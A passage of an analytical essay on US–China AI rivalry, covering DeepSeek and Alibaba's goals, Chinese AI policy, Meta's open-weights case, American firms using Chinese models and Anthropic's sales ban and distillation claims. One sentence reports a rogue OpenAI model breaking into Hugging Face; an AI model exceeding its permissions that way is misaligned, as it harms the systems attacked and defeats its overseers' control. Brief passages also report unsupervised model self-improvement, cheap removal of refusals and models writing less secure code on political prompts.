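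By then he thought the remaining gap with the United States was due to a lack of computing power. He attributed even the difference in talent to it, since researchers with fewer chips can run fewer experiments. He estimated that the largest models in the world use about 800 billion parameters at a time, while the largest Chinese ones use some tens of billions. (Many large models use only some of their parameters for each word.) He said that training a model that uses 800 billion at a time would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and that DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 chips from an older, weaker Nvidia series.

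In 2024, by contrast, he told Waves that Chinese companies lacked confidence and the knowledge of how to organise talented people. A founder talking to investors has good reason to stress a shortage that money can help fix. Still, the change in his account supports Amodei's view that chips are now China's main constraint.

Liang also saw a historic opening for Chinese AI chips. He expected the software around them to lose its poor reputation within a year, leaving factory capacity as the only real bottleneck. Yet he hoped DeepSeek would never have to design its own chips and could buy them at a reasonable price. He seems to want Chinese chips mainly because he can't get enough American ones.

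### Open source as a gift and a business

Liang told Waves that open source is "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". He said DeepSeek loses nothing by publishing, because secrecy only delays competitors, and engineers take pride in seeing other people build on their work. He told the investors in 2026 that DeepSeek had started out of goodwill towards the world and that openness was its original intention, whereas Zhipu seemed to publish its models under pressure. According to Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026), DeepSeek will probably keep even its most advanced models open.

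Liang also has a business argument. AI might one day make up a tenth of the economy, and he thinks others would find a way to stop any company that tried to keep that much for itself. A company that takes less is therefore more likely to survive long enough to build AGI. Feng (2026) remarks in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* that technology founders are not known for such restraint.

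DeepSeek charges enough for a server to pay for itself in ten months. A server that lasts five years would then earn back its price six times over, which is probably the source of Liang's figure of a sixfold profit. Anyone can download the model and sell access to it, but Liang says that other companies run it less efficiently and would make no money at DeepSeek's price. If DeepSeek tried to make a hundredfold profit, those companies could undercut it. Openness therefore costs DeepSeek little revenue as long as it has the lowest running costs and keeps its prices modest.

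Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company behind the Qwen models, has a different commercial reason to release its models openly. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that Qwen aimed to become "the 'Android' of the AI era", according to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*. Google gives away Android, its phone software, and makes money from the services people use on it. Alibaba rents out computing power, so it gains when developers build on its free models. Wu said developers had downloaded Qwen models more than 600 million times and produced over 170,000 variants.

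The Chinese government also promotes open models. In The Wire China, the researchers Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke expected that support to last, because the models bring China goodwill and soft power as well as developers. They also pointed out that the models often follow some of the party's rules by censoring politically sensitive topics.

### Superintelligence with no enemy named

Liang has been open from the start about wanting AGI. When 暗涌Waves asked him why a hedge fund would build language models, he answered that AGI was probably "one of the hardest things we can do next" (*The Madness of High-Flyer*, 2023). According to ChinaTalk, DeepSeek's mission statement is about unravelling the mystery of AGI with curiosity and includes nothing about safety, competition or the stakes for humanity.

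In the 2026 meeting he described the path to AGI as a staircase. The step for 2025 was reasoning models, and the step for 2026 was agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Continual learning would come next, where a model keeps improving from experience after training. He thought such a model could do everything people can do, including the research to develop its successor. Robots would come last, to do housework and look after old people. Some prominent Chinese scientists disagree with this order. Transformer reports that Zhu Songchun, who runs a Beijing institute devoted to general AI, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, both believe that true AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world.

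Wu went further than Liang in his September 2025 keynote at Alibaba's annual cloud conference. He said that AGI now appeared inevitable and would free people from 80% of their routine work, but that it was only a beginning. He said AI would go on to improve itself and surpass human intelligence, producing "super scientists" who would work on medicine, clean energy and interstellar travel. *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (afraw, 2025) describes the speech as the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously preached superintelligence, after years of cautious and practical talk. Wu did not present any country as an enemy. He thanked developers for supporting the technology industry in China and around the world, and Alibaba announced a partnership with Nvidia the same day.

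A year later, Alibaba (2026) announced that Qwen3.8-Max had spent a month improving itself through 33 cycles of designing experiments, checking data and correcting its own errors. The model's score on the Artificial Analysis index, a composite of standard tests, rose from 40 to 45. 李 (2026) reports in *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事* that people took no part in the process and that Wu regards this kind of self-improvement as the route to superintelligence. The same model later redesigned part of a chip over more than 60 hours and cut its area by 42%.

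Wu describes the same feedback loop that Anthropic hopes will widen the American lead, so the two sides largely agree about the technology. They disagree about what happens to the winner. Wu expects five or six giant AI clouds to serve the whole world. Liang hopes that DeepSeek will be one of many enormous companies. He expects OpenAI and Google to keep overtaking each other, and Anthropic to lose its early advantage in coding agents soon. He thinks China will probably make the most AI and sell it most cheaply, as it does with many other goods. Neither man predicts that anyone will gain a decisive strategic advantage. They could be wrong, and even if they are right, an American official might worry about China producing most of the world's AI.

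### What the government's plans ask for

The State Council set out China's main AI policy, the AI+ Initiative, in detail in August 2025. It targets more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Transformer points out that the document doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The initiative's most urgent aims are to boost growth and cope with demographic problems, and it resembles Internet+, a 2015 plan to spread the internet through Chinese industry.

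The 15th Five-Year Plan, which followed in March 2026, mentions AGI only to say that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer reads this as a sign that the government hasn't committed itself to any particular approach. The usual Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, is closer to "general-purpose AI", which suggests a technology with many uses more than a machine that equals a human. China's top economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

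Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke concluded in 2025 that China was not racing towards AGI. They wrote that most influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent and that there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. Transformer considers pooling the country's computing power necessary for any serious state programme to build AGI, and adds that Beijing has made no concerted effort to do so. The two sources are not independent, because Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the research behind Transformer's article.

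This is a good reason to doubt that China has a secret state project, but a weaker reason to doubt that it will build AGI. The United States doesn't pool its computing power either. Its labs are pursuing AGI with private money while the government helps with permits, contracts and export rules. Alibaba and DeepSeek could do the same, even under a government that mostly cares about factories.

Money is a more serious obstacle for them. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by early 2026, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Alibaba, the big Chinese spender, announced a three-year plan in February 2025 to invest 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) in AI infrastructure, or roughly $17 billion a year. In his speech that September, Wu put global investment in AI over the previous year at more than $400 billion. Alibaba's planned annual spending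 was about 4% of that.

Official safety documents suggest that Beijing sees AI as more than an ordinary industrial tool, since they address the risk of losing control of it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) shows that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Two months later Xi told the Politburo, the party's top leadership, that China needed systems for early warning and emergency response. A government-backed standards committee has since added the prevention of "loss of control" to its guidance. The binding rules, however, are mostly about content, and require models to uphold "core socialist values".

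Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, pledged in December 2024 to test models for safety before release. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but it hasn't published the results.

### Signs of greater ambition

The Chinese government's interest in AGI predates the Five-Year Plan. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to developing general AI, and the following month the city of Beijing published measures to promote it. At the April 2025 session where Xi asked for early warning systems, he also called for self-reliance in AI and a "whole-of-nation" effort, the party's term for concentrating the country's resources on a strategic goal. This is techno-nationalism, though Xi also told officials to focus on applications.

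Moderate amounts of state money have followed. A national AI investment fund started in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan, and two months later the planning agency announced a fund that would attract around a trillion yuan over 20 years for AI and other advanced technologies. According to 北京商报's *云栖搭台 阿里AI等爆款* (2026), Alibaba alone made capital investments of about 67.7 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026, more than the national AI fund's entire capital.

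The Chinese military also wants AI, and its doctrine has for years included predictions of "intelligentised" warfare. Anthropic says DeepSeek's models are already helping to coordinate drone swarms. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List, saying it had helped modernise the Chinese military. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis. None of this military work requires AGI, so it supports the claim that China is a dangerous competitor more than the claim that China is racing to build AGI.

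The authorities also treat AI researchers as a strategic asset. In early 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and scientists not to visit the United States, and *The Information* reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand over their passports. These restrictions could reflect a fear of leaks, a fear that researchers and executives will be arrested abroad, or both. Canada arrested Huawei's finance chief at Washington's request in 2018.

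The biggest change in 2026 has been how much companies are willing to spend. DeepSeek, which had no plans to raise money in 2024, now has outside investors. Alibaba had spent half of its planned 380 billion yuan by the middle of the year, according to *云栖观察｜阿里全栈AI攻坚之时* (叶, 2026). In September the company set a target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032, up from 5 or 6 today. Citi responded by raising its forecast for Alibaba's 2028 capital spending by 41%, to 283 billion yuan. That is about $39 billion at the exchange rate of Alibaba's original plan, and more than double the plan's yearly average.

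Alibaba says it can't build data centres fast enough for its customers, so it would probably spend much of this money on serving them even if Wu had never mentioned superintelligence. But the same chips can train larger models, and Alibaba plans future versions of Qwen with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. The 2025 verdict that China isn't racing towards AGI still describes government policy fairly well, but it no longer describes Alibaba.

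### Chinese replies to Amodei

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published his essay calling for slower AI progress and proposing measures to widen the American lead over the next three to five years. The best-known Chinese response appeared two days later in *Global Times*, a nationalist tabloid that belongs to the state-run *People's Daily*. People's Daily Online also carried the article.

Its first critic, the telecoms commentator Xiang Ligang, called Amodei's remarks "hostile" and "groundless". He also found them contradictory, because Amodei admits that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation but asks in the same essay for restrictions on China's chips and models. Amodei would answer that a stronger position makes a bargain easier to get. But Xiang has a point, because China has little reason to help slow AI down if that would keep China in second place.

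The other two critics focused on motives. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said that a company whose technology appears to decide the fate of nations looks like "strategic infrastructure" and becomes more valuable. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheap Chinese open models. *Global Times* chose these experts and their quotations, so they can't represent Chinese opinion as a whole. Their suspicions aren't unique to China, though. The newspaper also quoted an American investor who accused Amodei of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic.

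Yao Xu and Guo Borui of Fudan University in Shanghai had already published a more careful critique of the June essay in which Amodei set out conditions for joining his coalition. In *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), they argue that his proposal for mandatory testing would hardly affect Anthropic, which already tests its models, but would burden start-ups, universities and open-source developers. They also question why he would ban fully autonomous weapons only inside the United States, when the danger crosses borders. Fudan is a state university, but it isn't state media, and Yao and Guo summarise Amodei's case fairly before they criticise it. They accept that safety and self-interest can point in the same direction, but object that he presents as a universal safety policy something that protects Americans first.

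### How freely executives can speak

Chinese executives know that a careless speech can damage their companies and careers. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the co-founder of Alibaba, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. Within two weeks the authorities had stopped the stock market listing of his payments company, Ant Group, and he then largely disappeared from public view. Liang, who has influence and a good deal to lose, has been more cautious. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a January 2025 Reuters report carried by Fidelity, describes him as a young man among grey-haired academics, officials and heads of state-owned companies at an official symposium, where the government had invited him to comment on its policies.

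An executive may therefore avoid calling the United States an enemy for reasons unrelated to his beliefs. Beijing's official position is that AI is not a zero-sum game. Alibaba's shares trade in New York, and when Wu gave his 2025 speech the company was about to open its first data centres in France, the Netherlands and Brazil. A promise to defeat America would also help anyone in Washington who wanted tighter chip controls. Executives can also leave patriotic claims to state media. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, its representative said that more parameters raise a model's potential. *Moonshot AI releases ‘world’s largest open-source model’ Kimi K3* (Zhang, 2026), a *Global Times* report, presented the model as further proof of China's rising capabilities.

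The founders' statements about AGI are more informative. Government plans barely mention AGI, so a founder gains little official favour by talking about it. Liang also stated the same goal to journalists in 2023 and 2024 and to investors at a private meeting in 2026. In the leaked transcript of that meeting, he describes American labs as efficient competitors with far more chips. The transcript is the closest available evidence of what he says off the record, though he may have guessed that a talk to a roomful of investors would leak.

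The question that matters most to Altman and Amodei is what the Communist Party would do with AGI if a Chinese lab built it, and even a completely candid Liang could not settle that. Chinese law obliges companies to assist the state's intelligence work, and it is hard to imagine DeepSeek or Alibaba refusing. In practice, Chinese founders can act on their goodwill towards the world only as long as the party allows it, whereas American labs can go to court if they fall out with their government.

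## Open weights as an American strategic asset

Chinese labs publish the best open models today, but for two years the leading ones came from Meta. Its Llama family, which began in February 2023, gave developers everywhere capable models they could download and modify. When critics objected that this included developers in China, Mark Zuckerberg replied that openness was how America would stay ahead.

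### Zuckerberg's letter of July 2024

On 23 July 2024, two days before Altman's essay about the two futures of AI, Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. Much of Zuckerberg's letter explaining the decision, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, is about business. Meta makes its money from advertising, so it doesn't lose sales by giving a model away, as OpenAI would. Zuckerberg also didn't want to depend on a competitor's AI the way Facebook's apps depend on Apple's phones. He expected Llama to develop like Linux, the free operating system that overtook its proprietary rivals because so many outsiders improved it.

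He then turned to competition with China, which he had already raised with Congress in 2018 when discussing privacy. He argued that closing American models would not keep them from China because a model fits on a thumb drive, China is good at espionage, and most technology companies are bad at preventing it. In his view, closed models would therefore leave universities and start-ups without the best AI, while a few big companies and America's adversaries had it. He preferred that American labs publish their models and help the US government and its allies use each advance first.

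The risk of theft is a weaker argument for open weights than it looks, because a thief gets one version of a model, some time after its makers have it, and has to keep the theft secret. Publication gives every Chinese lab every version on the day of release, with instructions. Chinese companies also used fraudulent accounts to distill Anthropic's models, which they would hardly have needed to do if they had already stolen the weights.

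Zuckerberg's other claim, that openness would make the American model the one the world builds on, became more prominent after DeepSeek released R1. In January 2025 he told investors that there would be a global open-source standard and that it ought to be American for the sake of national advantage. Developers who settle on one family of models write tools for it and learn its quirks, so the next version already has a base of users. They also inherit its maker's decisions about what the model will and won't say. But a language model is much easier to replace than an operating system, so the comparison with Linux may exaggerate how long such a position lasts.

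### Llama and the two militaries

On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had built on Llama. Six authors, some of them from institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), had described the work in a paper that June. They fine-tuned an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters to process intelligence and answer questions for commanders, and called the result ChatBIT. They did not say whether it had entered service.

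Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the company said the PLA had no permission. It could do nothing more, because it couldn't take back the weights and had no real hope of winning a lawsuit against the PLA. Meta also said that one outdated model was irrelevant given China's spending on AI. Its head of AI research doubted that the team had achieved much with 100,000 military dialogue records, a tiny amount of training data by the field's standards.

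Three days later Meta announced that American defence and national security agencies, and contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril, could use Llama. Until then, its ban on military use had restrained the Pentagon without stopping the PLA. Meta also extended the offer to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and in 2025 to more allies in Europe and Asia.

ChatBIT is proof that published weights reach the Chinese military, but not that they help it much. The PLA has since turned to Chinese models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes procurement records that two US House committees examined. A July 2026 tender for a PLA cyber training facility required DeepSeek, and another military project called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet.

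### Washington and OpenAI adopt the idea

The Biden administration had tolerated open weights. A week after Zuckerberg's letter, a Commerce Department agency found too little evidence to justify restricting them and recommended watching for risks instead. The January 2025 diffusion rule controlled exports of the most powerful closed models' weights but exempted published weights.

The Trump administration went further and encouraged developers to publish their models' weights. Its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 argued, much as Zuckerberg's letter had a year earlier, that open models could become global standards in business and research, which gave them "geostrategic value". The plan left the decision to each developer. It mostly offered help through better access to computing power for start-ups and universities.

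OpenAI followed on 5 August with two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Altman had admitted after R1 that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. He now said he was excited for the world to build on "an open AI stack created in the United States, based on democratic values". The smaller model runs on a good laptop and the larger on a single data-centre GPU. Two days later OpenAI released GPT-5, which was considerably better, but kept its weights private.

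Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI's researchers tried to make it dangerous by fine-tuning the larger model for biology and hacking, as a hostile government might. It stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. In biology, it was at most slightly more capable than open models that anyone could already download, several of them Chinese. OpenAI thus judged the danger of its release partly by what China had already released, a test under which each new Chinese model makes it safer for an American lab to publish one.

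### Meta closes its best model and reopens a smaller one

Meta was already reconsidering its open approach. On 30 July 2025, a week after the Action Plan appeared, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a sign that Meta might become less open. Llama 4 had disappointed developers that spring. Meta had since paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new superintelligence group.

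That group's first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026. It was Meta's first without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Developers could not buy access unless Meta chose them for a private preview, which Fortune (2026) thought made the model more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Meta hoped to open later versions. The Next Web (2026) thought it more candid to say that a company that publishes its models loses the advantage of keeping its design ideas private while others try to catch up.

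Four months later Zuckerberg was campaigning for openness again. On 10 August Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a personal computer. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Meta distilled it from the closed Muse Spark and planned to open Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. Ars Technica expected those weights within a few weeks (*With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot*, 2026). Zuckerberg made a looser commitment in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, saying the company would "resume releasing some open source models soon". Meta ends 2026 with a mixed policy on openness and has lost its old position to Amazon's Ergo.

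Zuckerberg makes his national argument most fully in the August essay. He wants billions of people to use American systems, including open ones, because he thinks the leading models should "encode our values". He supports export controls on chips, which he says have slowed foreign labs, but opposes restrictions on foreign open models, which he argues would leave Americans with worse AI. He also defends distillation, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied for government help against distillation, and the Trump administration has promised to crack down on Chinese companies that do it. Zuckerberg doesn't explain how his principle would protect American start-ups without also protecting Chinese companies such as Moonshot.

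The chip controls fit reasonably well with the rest of his case, because a government can stop a shipment of processors much more easily than it can stop a file. His argument for open weights is harder to square with his concern about time. He calls even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable" and warns against delaying American releases by a month, but a lab that publishes its best weights immediately gives up whatever lead they contain. He could resolve this conflict by holding models back for a while before opening them, which seems to be roughly what Meta is doing, but he proposes no such rule in the essay.

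### The case against giving weights away

Many people who share Zuckerberg's view of China draw the opposite conclusion about open weights. In March 2024 the investor Vinod Khosla, an early backer of OpenAI, asked Marc Andreessen, who favours open models, whether he would open-source the Manhattan Project. Critics of open release argue that publishing weights gives away what a lab's computing power produced. If the United States refuses to sell China the chips for a very large training run, but an American company does the run and publishes the weights, China still benefits. Its engineers can also query a downloaded model as often as they like, and nobody can cut them off by closing an account.

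Chinese labs can improve American open-weight models and release the results. When DeepSeek released R1, it included smaller models that it had made by training Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on R1's answers, and Americans could download those too.

How much an American lab gives away depends on which model it publishes. By Raschka's figures, the best Chinese open model is about twelve weeks ahead of Ergo, so an American lab could publish a model as advanced as the Chinese one and give Chinese developers little they couldn't already download at home. If it published the best closed model, the three-month American lead would disappear that day. Zuckerberg's argument works reasonably well for models up to the level of the best Chinese open model, and Khosla's works for models above it.

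General scores can hide dangerous differences, though, especially in hacking. In September 2026 an American lab reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. For $4,400, someone could cut the Zhipu model's refusals of harmful requests from about 95% to between 3% and 6%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). An American model with published weights could be modified in the same way.

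Open models also help defenders. In the summer of 2026, a rogue OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, the main website where developers share models. Hugging Face said it used a Chinese open-weight model to fight back because closed models restrict cybersecurity work, according to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). An American company had turned to a Chinese model, which is close to what Zuckerberg had warned would happen if the United States neglected open models.

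### American companies on Chinese models

In April 2026 two Republican committee chairs in the House, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, began to investigate why American companies were adopting Chinese models. House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published the results on 20 November. Companies adopt the models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American systems. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, notes that this is true of both Silicon Valley start-ups and Fortune 500 companies. American law does not generally prohibit the use of Chinese models. Slashdot mentions technology executives, including Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, who openly recommend them to save money.

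The chairs studied three companies. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises some 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash, the food delivery company, has spent at least $5,000 on computing and running costs for each of 25 families of Chinese models that it has deployed. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi and sold it under its own name. The public learned that Kimi was the base model only when an independent developer recognised it.

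Garbarino and Moolenaar compare this to Huawei, whose cheap equipment spread through rural American phone networks until Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. Their own evidence suggests that AI models would be easier to replace. DoorDash thought it would need up to six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. The chairs' argument that models are harder to trace is stronger. A telephone mast has its maker's name on it, but a developer can rename a model and build it into other products, as Anysphere did, so its customers don't know what they would have to remove.

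They also worry that Beijing will exploit American dependence. Airbnb and DoorDash have paid Chinese developers nothing, and nobody in China can switch off a copy of a model that runs on an American server. But a Chinese lab can withhold the next version, and the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China note that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. Some new Chinese licences also require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, as Meta's Llama licence does for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Control over new versions gives China some leverage because models go out of date quickly, but much less than a supplier has when it can cut off a service overnight.

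The behaviour of Chinese models is a more serious concern than their supply. Running a Chinese model on American servers greatly reduces the risk that data will reach China, as the chairs acknowledge, but it doesn't change what the model learned in training. Independent researchers have found that some Chinese models write less secure code when a prompt mentions politically sensitive topics. An ordinary evaluation could easily miss this fault, which is a good reason to keep such models out of power grids and defence contracts, though perhaps not out of lower-risk uses such as a chatbot for changing holiday bookings.

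### Is the contest for adoption being lost?

The United States has lost its lead in model downloads. At the end of 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for up to 60% of downloads on Hugging Face. The Decoder, reporting a Stanford analysis, puts the share at 17.1% for Chinese developers and 15.8% for American ones in the year to August 2025. It also says that Qwen overtook Llama as the most downloaded family of language models in September 2025. The House chairs put the Chinese share at 41% over the past year. The studies count different things, so the Chinese share has not necessarily more than doubled, but both show Chinese developers ahead.

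Downloads are a crude measure of use. One company may download a model thousands of times automatically, while another downloads it once and serves millions of people. Download counts also leave out closed models, which earn American companies far more money than Chinese labs make from theirs, as Brookings points out. The News repeats an estimate that 80% of American AI start-ups use Chinese open models. The number appears to come from Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, who was talking only about the minority of start-ups that used open models.

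Jin and colleagues looked for mentions of Chinese models in American papers and patents. Scientists in the United States and China refer to these models at similar rates, and researchers at American companies mention them in their papers. American patents often cite Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but hardly ever Qwen or DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues suspect that lawyers and procurement rules discourage companies from disclosing their use of Chinese models, and Anysphere's silence about Kimi fits that explanation. Publication delays could also explain some of the difference, since the United States usually publishes patent applications 18 months after filing and many companies adopted Chinese models only recently.

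American chip controls may have helped to make these models attractive. Jin and colleagues found that after October 2022, Chinese researchers shifted towards compression, fine-tuning that needs less computing power, and ways to run models on modest hardware. Labs short of chips need these techniques, and the resulting models also appeal to companies like DoorDash. But China was promoting open source before the controls, and with unlimited chips its labs might have published even better models, or become rich enough to keep them closed.

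It is also unclear how much China gains when an American company uses its models for free. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues that using cheap open models in factories and robots produces real-world data that Chinese developers can use to improve the models. That could matter a great deal inside China. But when Airbnb runs Qwen on American servers, Alibaba gets no money and needn't receive any data. Alibaba's main benefit is that more developers know Qwen and might rent its cloud services.

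Garbarino and Moolenaar want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also want to build an American open-weight alternative, which Zuckerberg has wanted since 2024, though he would probably dislike the ban. The Energy Department has started an open-models programme for science. The obstacle to an American open model for businesses is that the labs with the best models have the least reason to publish them. Amazon rents out computing power and Nvidia sells chips, so both gain when a free model becomes popular, while OpenAI and Anthropic would be giving away what they sell.

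## Barred customers and Chinese-born researchers

DoorDash can run Alibaba's models without Alibaba's permission, but since September 2025 Anthropic has refused to sell access to Claude to any company that Alibaba controls, inside or outside China. The ban turned talk about democracies and their adversaries into a rule about who can be a customer. In June 2026 the US government imposed a much broader restriction, which cut off all foreigners from Anthropic's two strongest models. The talk has also affected the labs' own researchers, many of whom come from China.

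### Who counts as a Chinese customer

Anthropic's terms of service already ruled out use in China, but a Chinese company could open an account through a subsidiary registered elsewhere. The Decoder, citing the *Financial Times*, mentions a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore that help their owners get round American controls. On 4 September 2025 Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to companies "whose ownership structures subject them to control" from a place where Anthropic doesn't sell, wherever those companies operate. The ban covers any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in such places. Because the announcement says only that the ban "includes" these majority-owned companies, a smaller stake might also count if it brought control, for example through a right to appoint most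 of the directors, though Anthropic doesn't spell this out.

Suppose a Singapore company that makes accounting software for dentists wants Claude to answer its customers' questions. A Shenzhen company owns 60% of it, and its Singaporean founders own the rest. Anthropic won't serve it, even if all its staff, customers and data are in Singapore. If the Shenzhen company cut its stake to 40%, the Singapore company would pass the numerical test, though it might still fail the general one.

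Indirect ownership is less clear. If the Shenzhen parent owned 80% of a Cayman Islands holding company that owned 60% of the Singapore firm, multiplying the two stakes would give 48%, just under the threshold. But the parent would control the Singapore firm through the holding company, so the general wording would probably still bar the firm. A Singapore firm owned by three Chinese citizens living there would pass the numerical test, because the threshold applies to stakes held by companies, not to those held by individuals, whatever their nationality.

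Anthropic's main reason is that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or work with the intelligence services. It adds that subsidiaries could use Claude to build products that end up serving the Chinese military, or distill it and compete with "trusted" American and allied firms. The dentists' software company hasn't done any of these things. Anthropic bars it because of what Beijing might one day require of its parent, which Anthropic can't check. That worry is reasonable for a large technology company with military customers, but rather remote for a company that makes software for dentists.

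OpenAI had taken the simpler approach of restricting access by location. In June 2024 it told developers that from 9 July it would block traffic to its programming interface from countries it didn't support, including China. A Chinese-owned office in Singapore could still get access. Google doesn't offer its Gemini models in mainland China either. But location limits are easy to get round when another company resells the model. According to The Information, programmers in China could use both Anthropic's and Google's models through the coding tool Cursor until Cursor cut them off.

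Daily Tribune (2025) quotes a description of Anthropic's rule as the first "formal, public prohibition of this kind" by a major American AI company. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that Anthropic expected to lose low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

### Sixteen million exchanges with Claude

The ownership rule depends on companies telling Anthropic truthfully who owns them. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up, over 3.4 million to Moonshot, and some 150,000, or less than 1%, to DeepSeek, by far the most famous of the three.

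The labs bought access through proxy services, which resell American models from large networks of accounts and replace each account that gets banned. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' traffic with ordinary requests. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind answers it had already given, which makes good training material for a reasoning model. DeepSeek also asked for harmless replacements for questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to change the subject. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

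More accusations followed from several directions:

- OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions, according to Just Security.
- Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba in June of the largest such campaign it had yet seen. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, a *Global Times* article, cite a letter that Reuters had obtained.
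- Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in July that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3, as NDTV reports.
- American agencies including the National Security Agency named six Chinese companies in an advisory on 8 September. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) adds that Anthropic's own count had reached seven labs.
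- OpenAI accused Moonshot at the end of September, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

In a July statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the claim that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is common in both countries. The ministry repeated both points after the September advisory. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report that its spokesperson called the allegations groundless, the technique neutral and the American complaint a double standard.

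Distillation is an ordinary technique, as both the ministry and Anthropic say, but that doesn't answer the complaint about fraudulent accounts, which would break Anthropic's terms whatever the labs did with the answers. Anthropic says that it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, that data from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff, and that other companies had in some cases seen the same actors on their own platforms. It hasn't published the underlying records, and neither it nor the US government is neutral. But large-scale distillation probably took place, because several accusers with separate systems have described much the same behaviour.

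How much it helped is much less certain, as Kratsios's claim about Kimi K3 illustrates. Fable 5 had been on public sale for less than three weeks in total before Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, because Anthropic withdrew it for the second half of June. Moonshot could have used that time to improve a nearly finished model, but hardly to build one from scratch.

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is a difficult case for the ownership rule. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) says that its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly forbade his researchers to distill rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. As of August 2026, Anthropic hadn't accused ByteDance of anything, but the ownership rule applies to ByteDance's subsidiaries just as it does to MiniMax's.

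### The order of 12 June

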